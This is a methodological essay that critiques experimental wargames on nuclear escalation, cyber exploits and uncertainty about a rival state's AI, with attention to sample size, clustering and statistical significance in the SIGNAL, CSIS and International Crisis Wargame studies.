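Players bring their own knowledge to a game about real countries. Reddie, Booth and colleagues warn that players of Island Intercept, a game about cyber operations in a crisis over Taiwan, may caricature Washington and Beijing instead of working through the problem in front of them. Prior knowledge also makes it harder to study uncertainty. A player who follows the news already has an opinion about China's AI, and describing it as "unknown" in a briefing won't erase that opinion. The treatment would then be weaker for the best-informed players, who are often the ones researchers most want to study.

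Fictional countries reduce the problem but do not remove it. When the designers of SIGNAL, a game about nuclear weapons, tested early versions, players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though neither was labelled that way. The designers redrew the map and avoided having a red country. Invented states also lack history, allies and reputation, all of which leaders rely on when they judge how dangerous a rival's secret programme is.

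Researchers also have to decide whether players choose from a menu or write their own plans. Menus make answers easy to compare, but a menu with six military options and one diplomatic option steers players towards force. Players who write their own plans can propose things the researcher never thought of, such as joint inspections of data centres. Someone then has to judge whether each plan counts as escalation, ideally without knowing which briefing the team received. When there are more options, each is also chosen less often, so the researcher needs more games to detect a difference between briefings.

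In many wargames, a group of umpires called the white cell decides the consequences of players' actions. Good umpires can handle almost any plan, which is why Intelligence Rising can allow free actions. But an umpire who expects ignorance to be dangerous may unconsciously rule more harshly in games where players are ignorant. Fixed rules apply the same way to everyone and let a computer run hundreds of games, but the game then leaves out anything the rules don't cover.

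However, rules contain their own assumptions. SIGNAL's designers had to decide how to treat a player who used a nuclear weapon. A heavy automatic penalty would have discouraged the behaviour they wanted to study, so they made nuclear weapons cost about as much as other weapons and left players to punish one another. That choice is defensible, but it probably makes nuclear use more common than it would be among real leaders. Researchers can therefore interpret differences in nuclear use between the randomly assigned conditions more safely than the overall level of use.

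### How many independent decisions are there?

Real leaders consult advisers, so many wargames put players in teams. Discussion can expose a bad idea or let one forceful person dominate the decision. Grouping players also reduces the number of independent observations. If 100 players form 20 teams of five and each team submits one plan, the experiment has 20 outcomes. The team is the unit of analysis, so each team counts as one observation.

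Asking all 100 players for their own opinions after the discussion brings back some information, but less than 100 separate people would provide, since teammates have heard the same arguments. Statisticians call this similarity clustering. They measure it with r, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. If all groups have m members and everyone in a group receives the same treatment, the variance of an estimate grows by the factor

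design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would carry the same information. With five players per team and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 100 players carry as much information as about 45 independent people. That number would be 100 if teammates were no more alike than strangers (r = 0) and 20 if they always agreed (r = 1).

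With a design effect of 2.2, detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent takes about 850 players per condition, or 170 teams of five, instead of 385 players. Few researchers could recruit that many military officers. Detecting even a 20-point rise takes about 42 teams per condition.

Researchers can't avoid the loss by giving teammates different briefings and comparing people within the same team, because teammates talk to each other. A player whose briefing calls the rival's AI "unknown" will soon hear from a colleague that it is equal to their own, which removes the difference the experiment is meant to test.

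A more serious problem arises when each treatment has only one room. Let τ be the true effect, and let u be the amount by which a room's own discussion pushes its average answer up or down. Apart from the variation among individuals, the difference between the two rooms is

difference = τ + (u₁ − u₀).

Adding players to each room averages out individual quirks but does not change u₁ or u₀. If a retired general in the uninformed room persuades everyone to support a strike, nobody can tell whether the room was aggressive because of what it didn't know or because of the general. The design effect can't correct for this either, because with one room per condition there is no way to estimate how much rooms differ under the same condition.

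The solution is to randomly assign whole rooms to conditions, with several rooms in each. A researcher who can run only two rooms can split each into teams that don't talk to one another, or collect private answers before any discussion. If each person has received a randomly assigned briefing on paper, these private answers are as independent as survey answers. Comparing them with later answers also shows how much the discussion changed people's answers.

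In a two-sided game, opponents also affect each other, so the whole game is normally the safest unit of analysis. A game between two teams of five then produces one independent observation from ten people.

### A game and a survey on the same question

SIGNAL, short for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, is the largest attempt so far to meet these demands. Its designers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere wanted to know whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. These weapons have special effects, such as a small, precise explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment. Some strategists think leaders would be more willing to use them, while others think they strengthen deterrence. SIGNAL varied which weapons players had, but not what they knew about a rival's capability.

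Three players control the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds. They score points by building infrastructure, gaining resources and keeping their territory. In each round, players first place tokens where they might act and lay cards face down. The back of a card shows opponents whether it is nuclear, conventional or economic, but not which action it holds. Players can negotiate, threaten or bluff before they take turns to act. In every game, only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. These are all high-yield in the control games, while in the treatment games both countries also have tailored weapons.

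Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 online games, of which 209 were control games and 216 were treatment games. Of the 1,275 players, 850 had nuclear weapons. The players came from a Berkeley laboratory, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and a convenience sample. The regression results imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of games under either condition. The estimated effect of tailored weapons was less than half a percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 9, so the study rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

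Reddie and Goldblum worried that players who knew which round was last could attack in it without fear of revenge. Without that round, nuclear use was about 61 percent in control games and 66 percent in treatment games, a difference that chance could also easily explain.

They then gave the same question to 208 people in a factorial vignette experiment. Respondents advised the leader of an invented country as a rival planned a military base nearby, an unknown attacker struck through cyberspace, and a nuclear threat followed. Here tailored weapons had a large effect. About 33 percent of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64 percent of those who also had tailored weapons. (The article prints the underlying coefficient as 1.316 in one place and 1.136 in another. These percentages use 1.316, the only value that fits the other statistics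 in the article.)

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide between the survey and the game. Reddie and Goldblum see it as a sign that an experiment's setting affects its results. That seems right, but the two studies also differed in ways unrelated to how immersive they were.

The most obvious possible explanation is the survey's list of options. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options, while the others had one. If a third of people ticked each nuclear option roughly independently, about 70 percent would tick at least one of the three. So a longer list could produce an effect of this size even if nobody found tailored weapons especially tempting. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents who ranked a nuclear option first, the shares were about 9 and 15 percent, a difference that could be due to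 chance.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. The survey recorded one person's advice, while the game recorded whether anyone used a nuclear weapon over as many as five rounds. Someone did so in 73 percent of control games, which left less room for tailored weapons to increase use. Both studies suggested that tailored weapons might partly replace high-yield ones, but the effect was clear only in the survey, where the share recommending high-yield weapons fell from about 33 to 20 percent. The drop in the game was about two percentage points.

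SIGNAL also shows why the unit of analysis matters. Reddie and Goldblum repeated their analysis of nuclear use with the 850 nuclear-armed players as the unit instead of the 425 games. The estimated effect was identical, but the standard error fell from 0.218 to 0.154. These differ by a factor of the square root of two, the same as if each game had been entered twice. The most likely explanation is that both players in a game were given the game's result instead of their own. In that case r is one, the design effect is two, and the 850 players provide no more information than the 425 games. The conclusion doesn't change, because neither analysis found an effect. But if the estimate had been larger, the smaller standard error could have made a chance difference look like a real effect.

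Reddie and Goldblum also kept only games that lasted at least three rounds and in which no player quit. This can bias the comparison if tailored weapons affect who quits, just as dropping vignette readers who misremember the briefing can.

### What does a game add to a vignette?

Advocates of wargames argue that people take them more seriously than surveys. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie says that survey respondents have "no skin in the game", and that players who can win or lose are arguably more likely to reveal their true responses. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) makes a similar case for using experimental wargames to study AI in nuclear decisions, arguing that their results apply better to the real world than survey results do.

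The argument is plausible, but a player's stake in a game is a score, which people don't always care about. Letchford and colleagues saw players aim for a peaceful three-way tie that the rules made impossible, provoke others for fun, or fire nuclear weapons at random. They also found that complicated rules could make people give up, and that players made fewer poor opening moves after a practice round. Poor understanding can therefore distort a game, a problem that a half-page vignette mostly avoids.

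The comparison between SIGNAL and its survey shows that the two methods can give different answers, but not which is more realistic, because there is no record of real nuclear crises with and without tailored weapons to check them against. The game's players faced retaliation and the survey's respondents did not, which is a reason to trust the game more, but retaliation may not explain its null result. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, suggest another reason: both nuclear powers always had the same weapons, and having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than having a particular kind.

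The case for games is stronger when the question is about interaction. SIGNAL's players asked for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, offered to protect Orange with their own arsenals, and made and broke alliances. The online version recorded their messages and the threats they withdrew before acting. A researcher can use a vignette to ask people whether they would make such a promise, but not to find out whether a rival would believe it. In Sandia's preliminary analysis, which Reinhardt and colleagues present only as an illustration, games with tailored weapons escalated faster once conflict had begun. A researcher who recorded only whether nuclear use occurred would miss such a difference.

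A better test would randomly assign people to a vignette, a game with a scripted opponent or a game with a live one, and keep the briefing, the options and the first decision the same in all three. If "unknown" AI affected that decision differently in the vignette and the scripted game, the game setting would be responsible. Comparing later rounds of the scripted and live games would then show how much a live opponent changes decisions. Reddie and Goldblum randomised weapons within both their game and their survey, but did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

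## What happened when players did not know how much AI their rival had?

Only one published experiment appears to have randomised what people knew about a rival state's AI. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of CSIS ran it as a wargame in early 2023 and published the results in June 2024. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. Players who did not know how much AI their rival used behaved in most respects much like those who did, but they hit back harder once the fighting had spread. With so few players, both the similarities and the difference are uncertain.

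### A crisis over a small ally

Players acted as Green, a nuclear power with a treaty to protect a small state called Orange. Purple, another nuclear power, was in a dispute with Orange over territory at sea. Both powers had a second-strike capability. Green aimed to deter Purple from moving against Orange and to keep any war limited. The game was 1.5-sided, with Purple following a script in which it escalated every round, whatever Green did.

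The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group read that Purple's AI capabilities were known and on a par with Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI, but not how Purple had built it into its decision-making.

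In the first round, before any fighting had begun, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, with six each in the diplomatic, informational, economic and military categories. The options in each category ranged from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most severe).

The second round opened with Purple firing 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Orange intercepted half of them. The rest damaged a frigate, destroyed an ammunition depot and killed perhaps 20 of Orange's personnel, along with four military advisers from Green. Each player then recommended a military response and chose which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit. A battle network connects an armed force's sensors to its weapons. Players could target the sensors, the communication links, the computers that process data, the decision-making layer or the weapons, which planners call effectors.

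In the third round, Purple launched conventional strikes across the region. It tried to kill Orange's leaders and hit Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, bomber airfields and submarine ports. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces. Purple then threatened to widen its attacks, possibly with nuclear weapons, if Green struck again, but players chose another military response.

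Players also rated, on a scale of 1 to 6, the risk that their response would trigger nuclear escalation. A 1 meant no risk, 2 a limited conventional confrontation, 3 conventional strikes on nuclear forces and their command systems, 4 a limited nuclear attack, 5 a large nuclear attack on nuclear forces, and 6 a large nuclear attack on civilians.

### What the players chose

| Round | Outcome | Informed group | Uninformed group | Significant difference? |
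|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruments used | Most combined several | Most combined several | No |
| 1 | Average severity | Similar | Similar | No |
| 1 | Mildest options (level 1) | 10 choices | 4 choices | Not claimed |
| 1 | Mid-level options (level 3) | 14 choices (36%) | 23 choices (60%) | Not claimed |
| 2 and 3 | Part of the network targeted | Leaned towards processing and decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
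| 2 | Perceived nuclear risk | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
| 3 | Perceived nuclear risk | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| 3 | Strength of conventional response | Limited strikes | Stronger, more decisive strikes | Yes |

The discussions partly explain the players' choices. In the first round, both groups wanted to talk to Purple and to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region. The informed players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake the extra surveillance for preparations to attack. They mostly decided this was unlikely, since the past behaviour used to train the software would include a great deal of surveillance and very few wars. The uninformed players put more effort into diplomacy, partly to find out what Purple's AI could do. They believed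 the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's systems.

CSIS takes these discussions as evidence against the idea that AI creates a security dilemma. But some uninformed players expected Purple to respond to the extra surveillance by deploying its own forces, which is how a security dilemma develops. They thought the information was worth the risk. Because Purple followed a script, the game could not show whether they were right.

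Once fighting began, the informed players saw an attack on Purple's decision-making layer as a way to slow the crisis and prevent retaliation at machine speed. They were more hesitant to attack the processing layer because it consists largely of data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. The uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons, because this would limit Purple's ability to retaliate however good its AI was. Some also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old data and giving even worse advice.

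By the third round, everyone considered Purple hostile. The informed players chose limited strikes, which they hoped both Purple's leaders and its algorithms would read as restraint. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or striking hard enough to persuade Purple to stop. They wanted a stronger conventional response to make up for what they did not know, but stayed below the nuclear threshold.

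### Did ignorance change the first response?

The first-round counts suggest that uncertainty about the rival's AI affected players' decisions. Players who knew their rival's AI capability made more than twice as many of the mildest choices as uninformed players, who favoured the middle of the scale. CSIS suggests that informed players trusted an AI-equipped rival to notice weak signals, while uninformed players acted more strongly to find out what Purple, the rival, could do.

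The counts do not quite fit the number of players. If 14 choices are 36 percent of one group's total and 23 are 60 percent of the other's, each group made about 39 choices, or 78 in all, but 29 players with three choices each should have made 87. Three players' answers may be missing, since 13 players per group would have made exactly 39 choices. That would still not fully explain the 60 percent figure, because 23 out of 39 is 59 percent and 23 out of 38 is nearly 61.

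If each group did make 39 choices, a standard test of 14 against 23 gives a p-value of about 0.04. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the briefing made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about 0.07. For the mildest options, 10 against 4, the two tests give about 0.08 and 0.14.

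All four figures treat the 78 choices as if 78 different people had made them. In lecture slides on wargame data, Reddie (2024) lists possible units of analysis, including the whole game, each player in a game and each player in a single round, but not the single choice. If one player's three choices are even slightly alike, with a clustering coefficient r above about 0.04, the standard test no longer reaches the 0.05 threshold. With r = 0.3, the p-value is about 0.11. The correction could also lower the p-value, since a player might deliberately combine a mild option with a severe one.

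Also, level 3 stood out only after the results were in. No theory of escalation predicted a difference at that level in particular, and a gap at level 2 or level 4 would have been just as easy to explain. Comparing two groups at six levels gives roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one "significant" gap by luck.

The researchers found no significant difference in average severity. If the pattern is real and the two averages were in fact equal, the informed group must have offset its extra mild choices by choosing levels above 3 more often, or by choosing more severe levels when it did. Not knowing would then have moved players towards the middle of the scale from both ends, which neither the fear hypothesis nor the caution hypothesis predicts.

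### What the similar results can rule out

CSIS presents the lack of significant differences as a finding in its own right, and concludes that knowledge of a rival's AI did not change early crisis strategy or the perceived risk of nuclear war. Whether that follows depends on how large a difference the study could have detected. With groups of 14 and 15 people, the usual threshold and 80 percent power,

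smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/14 + 1/15) ≈ 1.04 standard deviations.

The standard deviation measures how much individual answers typically differ from the average. For a yes-or-no choice, a difference this large would be like the share of players answering yes rising from 27 to 73 percent. Few changes to one paragraph of a briefing are likely to have such a large effect. A difference of half a standard deviation, which social scientists conventionally call medium-sized, would have gone undetected about three times in four. These figures are optimistic because the calculation treats players as independent, although they deliberated together.

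Not knowing how much AI a rival had could have made players considerably more fearful or considerably calmer without the effect showing up in the results. Even if the two groups had given the same average rating of nuclear risk, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would have extended about three quarters of a standard deviation in each direction.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval (by convention, 90 percent) lies within that limit. Even if the true effect is zero, an experiment needs about 70 independent people per group for an 80 percent chance of passing with a limit of half a standard deviation, and about 430 with a limit of a fifth.

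The measure of nuclear risk has its own weakness, because it combines the likelihood of escalation with its severity. A player who thinks that limited conventional retaliation is almost certain but sees a 5 percent chance of a large nuclear attack could reasonably answer 2 or 5. If not knowing about Purple's AI raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack from 2 percent to 10 percent, most players might still answer 2, since conventional retaliation would remain the most likely outcome. Their answers would not show the fivefold increase in perceived nuclear risk, which is the kind of change the study was meant to find. A researcher could avoid the problem by asking for a separate probability for each outcome.

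CSIS also emphasizes that no player relied on a single instrument, such as military force alone, and treats combining instruments as a constant of strategy that AI will not change. The players' discussions do show that they had reasons for combining diplomacy with other measures. But the count by itself is weak evidence, because random choices from the menu could easily have produced it. Someone who picked three of the 24 options at random would take all three from the same instrument's set only about 4 percent of the time. If all 29 players had picked at random, there would have been about a 31 percent chance that none of them relied on a single instrument.

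The game could not test the study's claim that AI "does not pose risks on its own," because Purple and Green had AI in both conditions and the researchers varied only what players knew about Purple's AI. The researchers also describe some results as showing that the "balance" of AI capabilities had no effect, but the informed group read that the two sides had equal capabilities, and no players read that either side was ahead.

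Jensen's work on cyber weapons has drawn a similar criticism. In *What do we know about cyber escalation*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of escalation. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, replied that the studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis, so the claims were extrapolations. The AI study is better designed because it randomised the condition of interest, but its broader conclusions go well beyond that condition.

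### The stronger response in the third round

The significant result in the third round needs a different kind of scrutiny, because here the danger is a false alarm. The researchers compared the groups on at least six outcomes: the instruments used, their average severity, the targets, perceived risk in each of two rounds, and the strength of the final response. If the briefing had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent of one another,

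P(at least one significant result) = 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The figure is somewhat lower when the outcomes are related, but still well above 5 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/6, or about 0.008. At that threshold, a p-value of 0.005 for the third-round response would be significant, but 0.04 would not. No correction would be necessary if the researchers had named this response as their main outcome before the game, because it would not then be one of six candidates.

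Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 29 players, an estimate must be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect of not knowing were 0.3 standard deviations, any significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice the true size. So even if the uninformed players were reacting to not knowing, a larger study would probably find a weaker reaction.

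The separate rooms are a more serious problem, because one persuasive speaker or facilitator can influence everyone in a room. By the third round, the players had been deliberating for two rounds, and the slogan "escalating to de-escalate" may have spread from a single person. The researchers ran the exercise twice, so there may have been four rooms instead of two, but that would barely help. There are only six ways to label two of four rooms as informed and two as uninformed, so even if both uninformed rooms were more aggressive than both informed ones, a two-sided test on rooms would give a p-value of 2/6, or about 0.33.

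With 29 players, the two groups could also have differed by chance in ways that matter, and the researchers mention age, gender and type of experience. If ten of the players had been career military officers, a random split into groups of 14 and 15 would put at least seven of them in the same group about a quarter of the time. Researchers who expect such differences to matter can pair similar players before the game and randomly assign one of each pair to each group.

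If the briefing did cause the difference, it is still unclear which part of it did. Players who were told Purple's AI capability were also told that it equaled their own, so the comparison lacks information equivalence, meaning that the two groups may have differed in how strong they believed Purple was as well as in how certain they were. The uninformed players may have imagined a stronger Purple, and parity may have reassured the informed ones. Players told that Purple was far ahead might have responded even more strongly than those told its capability was unknown. In that case, the danger would come from believing that one is behind, and better intelligence about a rival would sometimes make matters worse.

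The players' comments are some evidence that uncertainty itself mattered. The uninformed group described its stronger response as a way to offset an intelligence gap, and it had complained in the first round about not understanding Purple's AI. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and groups often settle on an explanation after making a choice. Still, the uninformed players would have had less cause to keep mentioning the missing information if they had struck harder for an unrelated reason.

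CSIS also concludes from the timing that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely "but only once" the states are fighting. This doesn't follow from finding a significant difference in the third round and none in the first, because a true effect of the same size in both rounds could easily reach significance in one and miss it in the other. To support "only", the researchers would have to show that the effect was larger in the third round than in the first, and testing for that interaction would need far more than 29 players. The two rounds also used different tasks. Players first chose three responses of any kind and later chose a single military one.

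The scenario also limits how well the third-round result can test the fear hypothesis. Theorists worry most that a leader will strike first because a rival's AI might make a disarming attack possible. In this game, Purple always struck first, so Green's players were deciding how hard to retaliate. They also knew that Green had a second-strike capability. Purple's attacks on radars, bombers and submarine ports gave them some reason to doubt that capability, but nobody learned that Purple's AI could find Green's submarines. A stronger conventional reply under those conditions could reflect fear, but a calm player might also choose it to reduce Purple's remaining forces while they were still easy to find.

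The study therefore supports a hypothesis worth testing: once a conventional war is under way, people who do not know how much AI a rival uses choose stronger conventional responses than people who believe the rival uses as much as they do. It gives little reason to think that this knowledge is irrelevant to diplomacy, targeting or the perceived risk of nuclear war. Governments could sensibly follow CSIS in making the extent of a rival's AI use an intelligence priority, since the information has many uses. But the study does not justify assuming that uncertainty about a rival's AI affects a crisis only after the first missile strikes.

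### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No replication appears to have been published by late 2026. The researchers suggested extending the study with more players, including more from outside the United States, and comparing experts with the general public, because experts are often wrong and can be slow to notice change. They also suggested briefings that described Purple as having no AI, or more AI than Green. These briefings would begin to separate the effect of not knowing how much AI Purple has from the effect of what players imagine it has.

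Later research has mostly been on other topics. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) used an experimental wargame to study how decision-makers respond to and use cyber operations. Current projects in CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* include AI tools for mediators. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, from the summer of 2026, is based on an exercise in which an AI agent plays Beijing in a contest over cyber strategy.

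The Futures Lab also has a formal model, described in The Republic of Agora (2024), of when a state should reveal a secret military capability during a crisis. Revealing it can replace direct military pressure, because the adversary revises its estimate of the state's power and becomes more likely to back down. The wargame suggests a possible second reason to reveal a capability. If uninformed opponents really do retaliate more harshly, a state whose AI only matches its opponent's could reduce the retaliation by disclosing it. A state that was far ahead or far behind could not count on this, since the players who chose limited strikes had been told that the two sides' AI capabilities were equal.

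Some later exercises vary how much AI the rivals have but are designed for discussion. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes one held in Washington on 10 April 2025 with more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. Groups discussed four imagined worlds that differed in their level of AI, rules and amount of human oversight, including a stable world with AI and an AI arms race. The format suits the institute's aim of bringing out risks and opportunities, but because several features change from one world to the next, a difference between two groups' conclusions could not be traced to the level of AI alone.

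In September 2026, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* called for wargames that control their variables, test specific hypotheses and run enough times to produce statistically meaningful results. The 2023 game did reasonably well on the first two criteria but was run far too few times to meet the third.

The researchers could test the third-round result directly by naming the strength of the conventional response as the main outcome in advance and having each player answer privately before any discussion. They would then need about 63 people per group, or 126 in all, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80 percent power. That is more than four times the number who played in 2023, but Schneider and colleagues recruited 580 players for their game about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. Adding a third group, whose analysts judge with low confidence that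 Purple's AI equals Green's, would raise the total to about 190. If that group chose a stronger conventional response than the informed group, uncertainty would be a more likely explanation than a belief that Purple was ahead.

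## What do wargames about other hidden weapons show?

The International Crisis Wargame gave some teams a hidden cyber weapon that could disable a rival's nuclear command systems. It had 580 players, twenty times as many as the CSIS game about a rival's AI. Schneider and colleagues ran it between May 2018 and May 2020 to test whether uncertainty leads to fear or caution, or whether misplaced certainty is the real danger. Some teams that had the weapon planned a nuclear attack, but teams that were vulnerable to it and didn't have it themselves never did. They concluded that certainty about a weapon is more dangerous than uncertainty about a weakness. The experiment is good evidence that the teams behaved differently, but much weaker evidence that certainty was the reason.

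### A weapon and a weakness

Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power. Nobody played its equally strong neighbour, Other State. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In scenario 2, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers being the first to use them. For each scenario, each team wrote a plan and ticked its actions on a list of sixteen, from diplomacy to nuclear attack.

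Each team also learned from two handouts whether it had an exploit (a way to break into a computer system) that worked against Other State's nuclear command, and whether Other State had an exploit against Our State. The combinations gave four conditions: exploit only, vulnerability only, both, and neither.

Teams with the exploit read that it had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons. They also read that nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last, and that Other State might eventually trace the attack. Teams with the vulnerability read that Other State had nearly the same weapon and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Every other team read that it had no access or no vulnerability.

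Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave in a crisis, so Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the weapon unrealistically powerful. If even that weapon had made no difference, weaker ones would be unlikely to matter. It did make a difference, but the result may not apply to weaker weapons. Schneider and colleagues think a near-perfect weapon like this is unlikely to exist unless a state builds a highly centralised command system with very few backups.

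More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and about one in six had expertise in nuclear weapons. They also seem to have understood the scenario. In an online session, 97.5 percent of players answered the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73 percent of people who read the same material in a survey.

Schneider and colleagues call their design "quasi-experimental". The term usually describes a study without random assignment, but they randomly assigned teams to the four conditions. They don't define the term, but they contrast wargames with "pure experiments" and mention that immersion, expertise and group discussion may set the two apart. They also had less control over the setting than they would in a laboratory. They recruited players at military colleges, universities, a nuclear laboratory and a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts,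 and some teams had their own room while others shared one. This looser control makes the results noisier and harder to apply to other people, but it doesn't bias the comparison between conditions if the random assignment worked.

### What the teams chose

| | Exploit only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in scenario 1 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Nuclear alert in scenario 1 | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
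| Nuclear use in scenario 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams in scenario 2 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Nuclear use in scenario 2 | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

In scenario 1, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. In scenario 2, 85 percent planned air attacks and 81 percent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 percent planned to use nuclear weapons. Discussion restrained some players. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack as head of government reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

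Far more teams used the cyber weapon. Among teams with only the exploit, 45 percent used it in scenario 1 and 82 percent in scenario 2. Among teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability, about half as many used it in scenario 1, but 92 percent did in scenario 2. Schneider and colleagues infer that fear of a similar attack deterred some teams in the milder crisis but no longer deterred them in the severe one.

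Just over 30 percent of the teams with no exploit also planned a cyber attack on Other State's nuclear command in scenario 2, although their handout stated that they had no access. Schneider and colleagues see this as a sign of overconfidence. The attack was one of the sixteen actions listed on every team's form, so some players may instead have assumed that it was possible. But that can't fully explain the result, because some of these teams made the attack central to their written plans.

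### Which differences exceed chance?

The percentages imply that eight of the 50 teams with an exploit planned nuclear use in scenario 2, compared with none of the 47 without one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 29 percentage points. The overall rate of 9 percent fits nine teams slightly better than eight, and nine would give a smaller p-value. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six or seven outcomes, and the misplaced-certainty hypothesis had predicted it.

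Most of the other differences could easily be due to chance:

| Comparison | Teams | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use in scenario 2, exploit only against both | 5 of 24, 3 of 26 | about 0.5 |
| Nuclear alert in scenario 1, exploit against no exploit | 22 of 57, 16 of 58 | about 0.2 |
| Nuclear alert in scenario 2, exploit against no exploit | about 44 of 50, 35 of 47 | about 0.1 |
| Exploit use in scenario 1, exploit only against both | 12 of 27, about 7 of 30 | about 0.1 |

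These counts are calculated from rounded percentages, so some may be off by one team. Schneider and colleagues say the exploit affected nuclear alert in scenario 1 more than the vulnerability did. If the true gap were the 11 points they observed, a study would need about 280 teams per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Schneider and colleagues find the exploit-only teams the most troubling, but the data also do not show that an exploit is more dangerous when the state holding it is itself safe from attack.

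The rise in exploit use from 45 to 82 percent is large, but some of it may come from players carrying out an earlier plan rather than reacting to a worse crisis. The researchers did not randomise the order of the scenarios, and every team that played both saw the milder crisis first. Many players said they were saving the exploit for later. Twenty teams played only scenario 1, so the two percentages describe slightly different groups.

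### How exposed teams behaved

The fear hypothesis predicts that teams that were vulnerable and had no exploit of their own would be the most likely to use nuclear weapons. None of these 23 teams did, while five of the 24 teams that had only an exploit did, which is the reverse of the predicted order (p-value of about 0.05). This doesn't show that vulnerability is harmless, because even if each vulnerable team without an exploit had a 12 percent chance of using nuclear weapons, all 23 would still hold back about one time in twenty.

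In the vulnerability-only condition, 60 percent of players in scenario 1 and 48 percent in scenario 2 said the weakness had restrained their nuclear use. These answers are not fully independent, because teammates had just agreed on a plan. Some players also described doubts about whether their weapons would work, rather than caution. One explained that the team didn't think it would be able to launch, given Other State's exploit, and another had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". This differs from holding fire because the situation is unclear, since a leader who holds fire because the weapons may not work might attack as soon as engineers find a fix.

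Many exposed teams protected their ability to retaliate by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. Some hoped to deter Other State by announcing these measures. One team that had both the exploit and the vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system.

That order looks especially dangerous because, among teams with an exploit in scenario 2, nearly nine in ten planned to attack the kind of system whose failure would trigger this team's retaliation. If two such teams had faced each other, a cyber attack that one side considered mild could have started a nuclear war. The game could not show this because no team had a live opponent.

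It is also unclear how much the vulnerability contributed to delegation and automation. Neither was on the list of sixteen actions, so the evidence comes from what teams happened to write in their plans, and Schneider and colleagues do not report how often either appeared in each condition. Teams that believed their command system was safe might sometimes have delegated too.

### Was certainty the cause?

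The researchers randomised what each team had and described the same uncertainty in every copy of each handout, so no exploit team had more reason than another to trust its weapon. The comparison therefore shows that having the exploit made nuclear use more likely, but it does not show whether confidence in the exploit had the same effect.

The exploit gave teams a new option and may also have made them more confident. Even a leader who judged the exploit's chances perfectly might attack more readily with a weapon that can stop the enemy from launching. The handout described success as highly probable, so players who expected the exploit to work believed what they had read.

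Fear could also have led teams to use the exploit. The most common reason players gave for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Both confident and frightened teams might want that, and one player said they were worried that Other State was about to launch. In scenario 2, every team had learned that the enemy was considering a first strike, and a frightened team without the exploit could do little about it.

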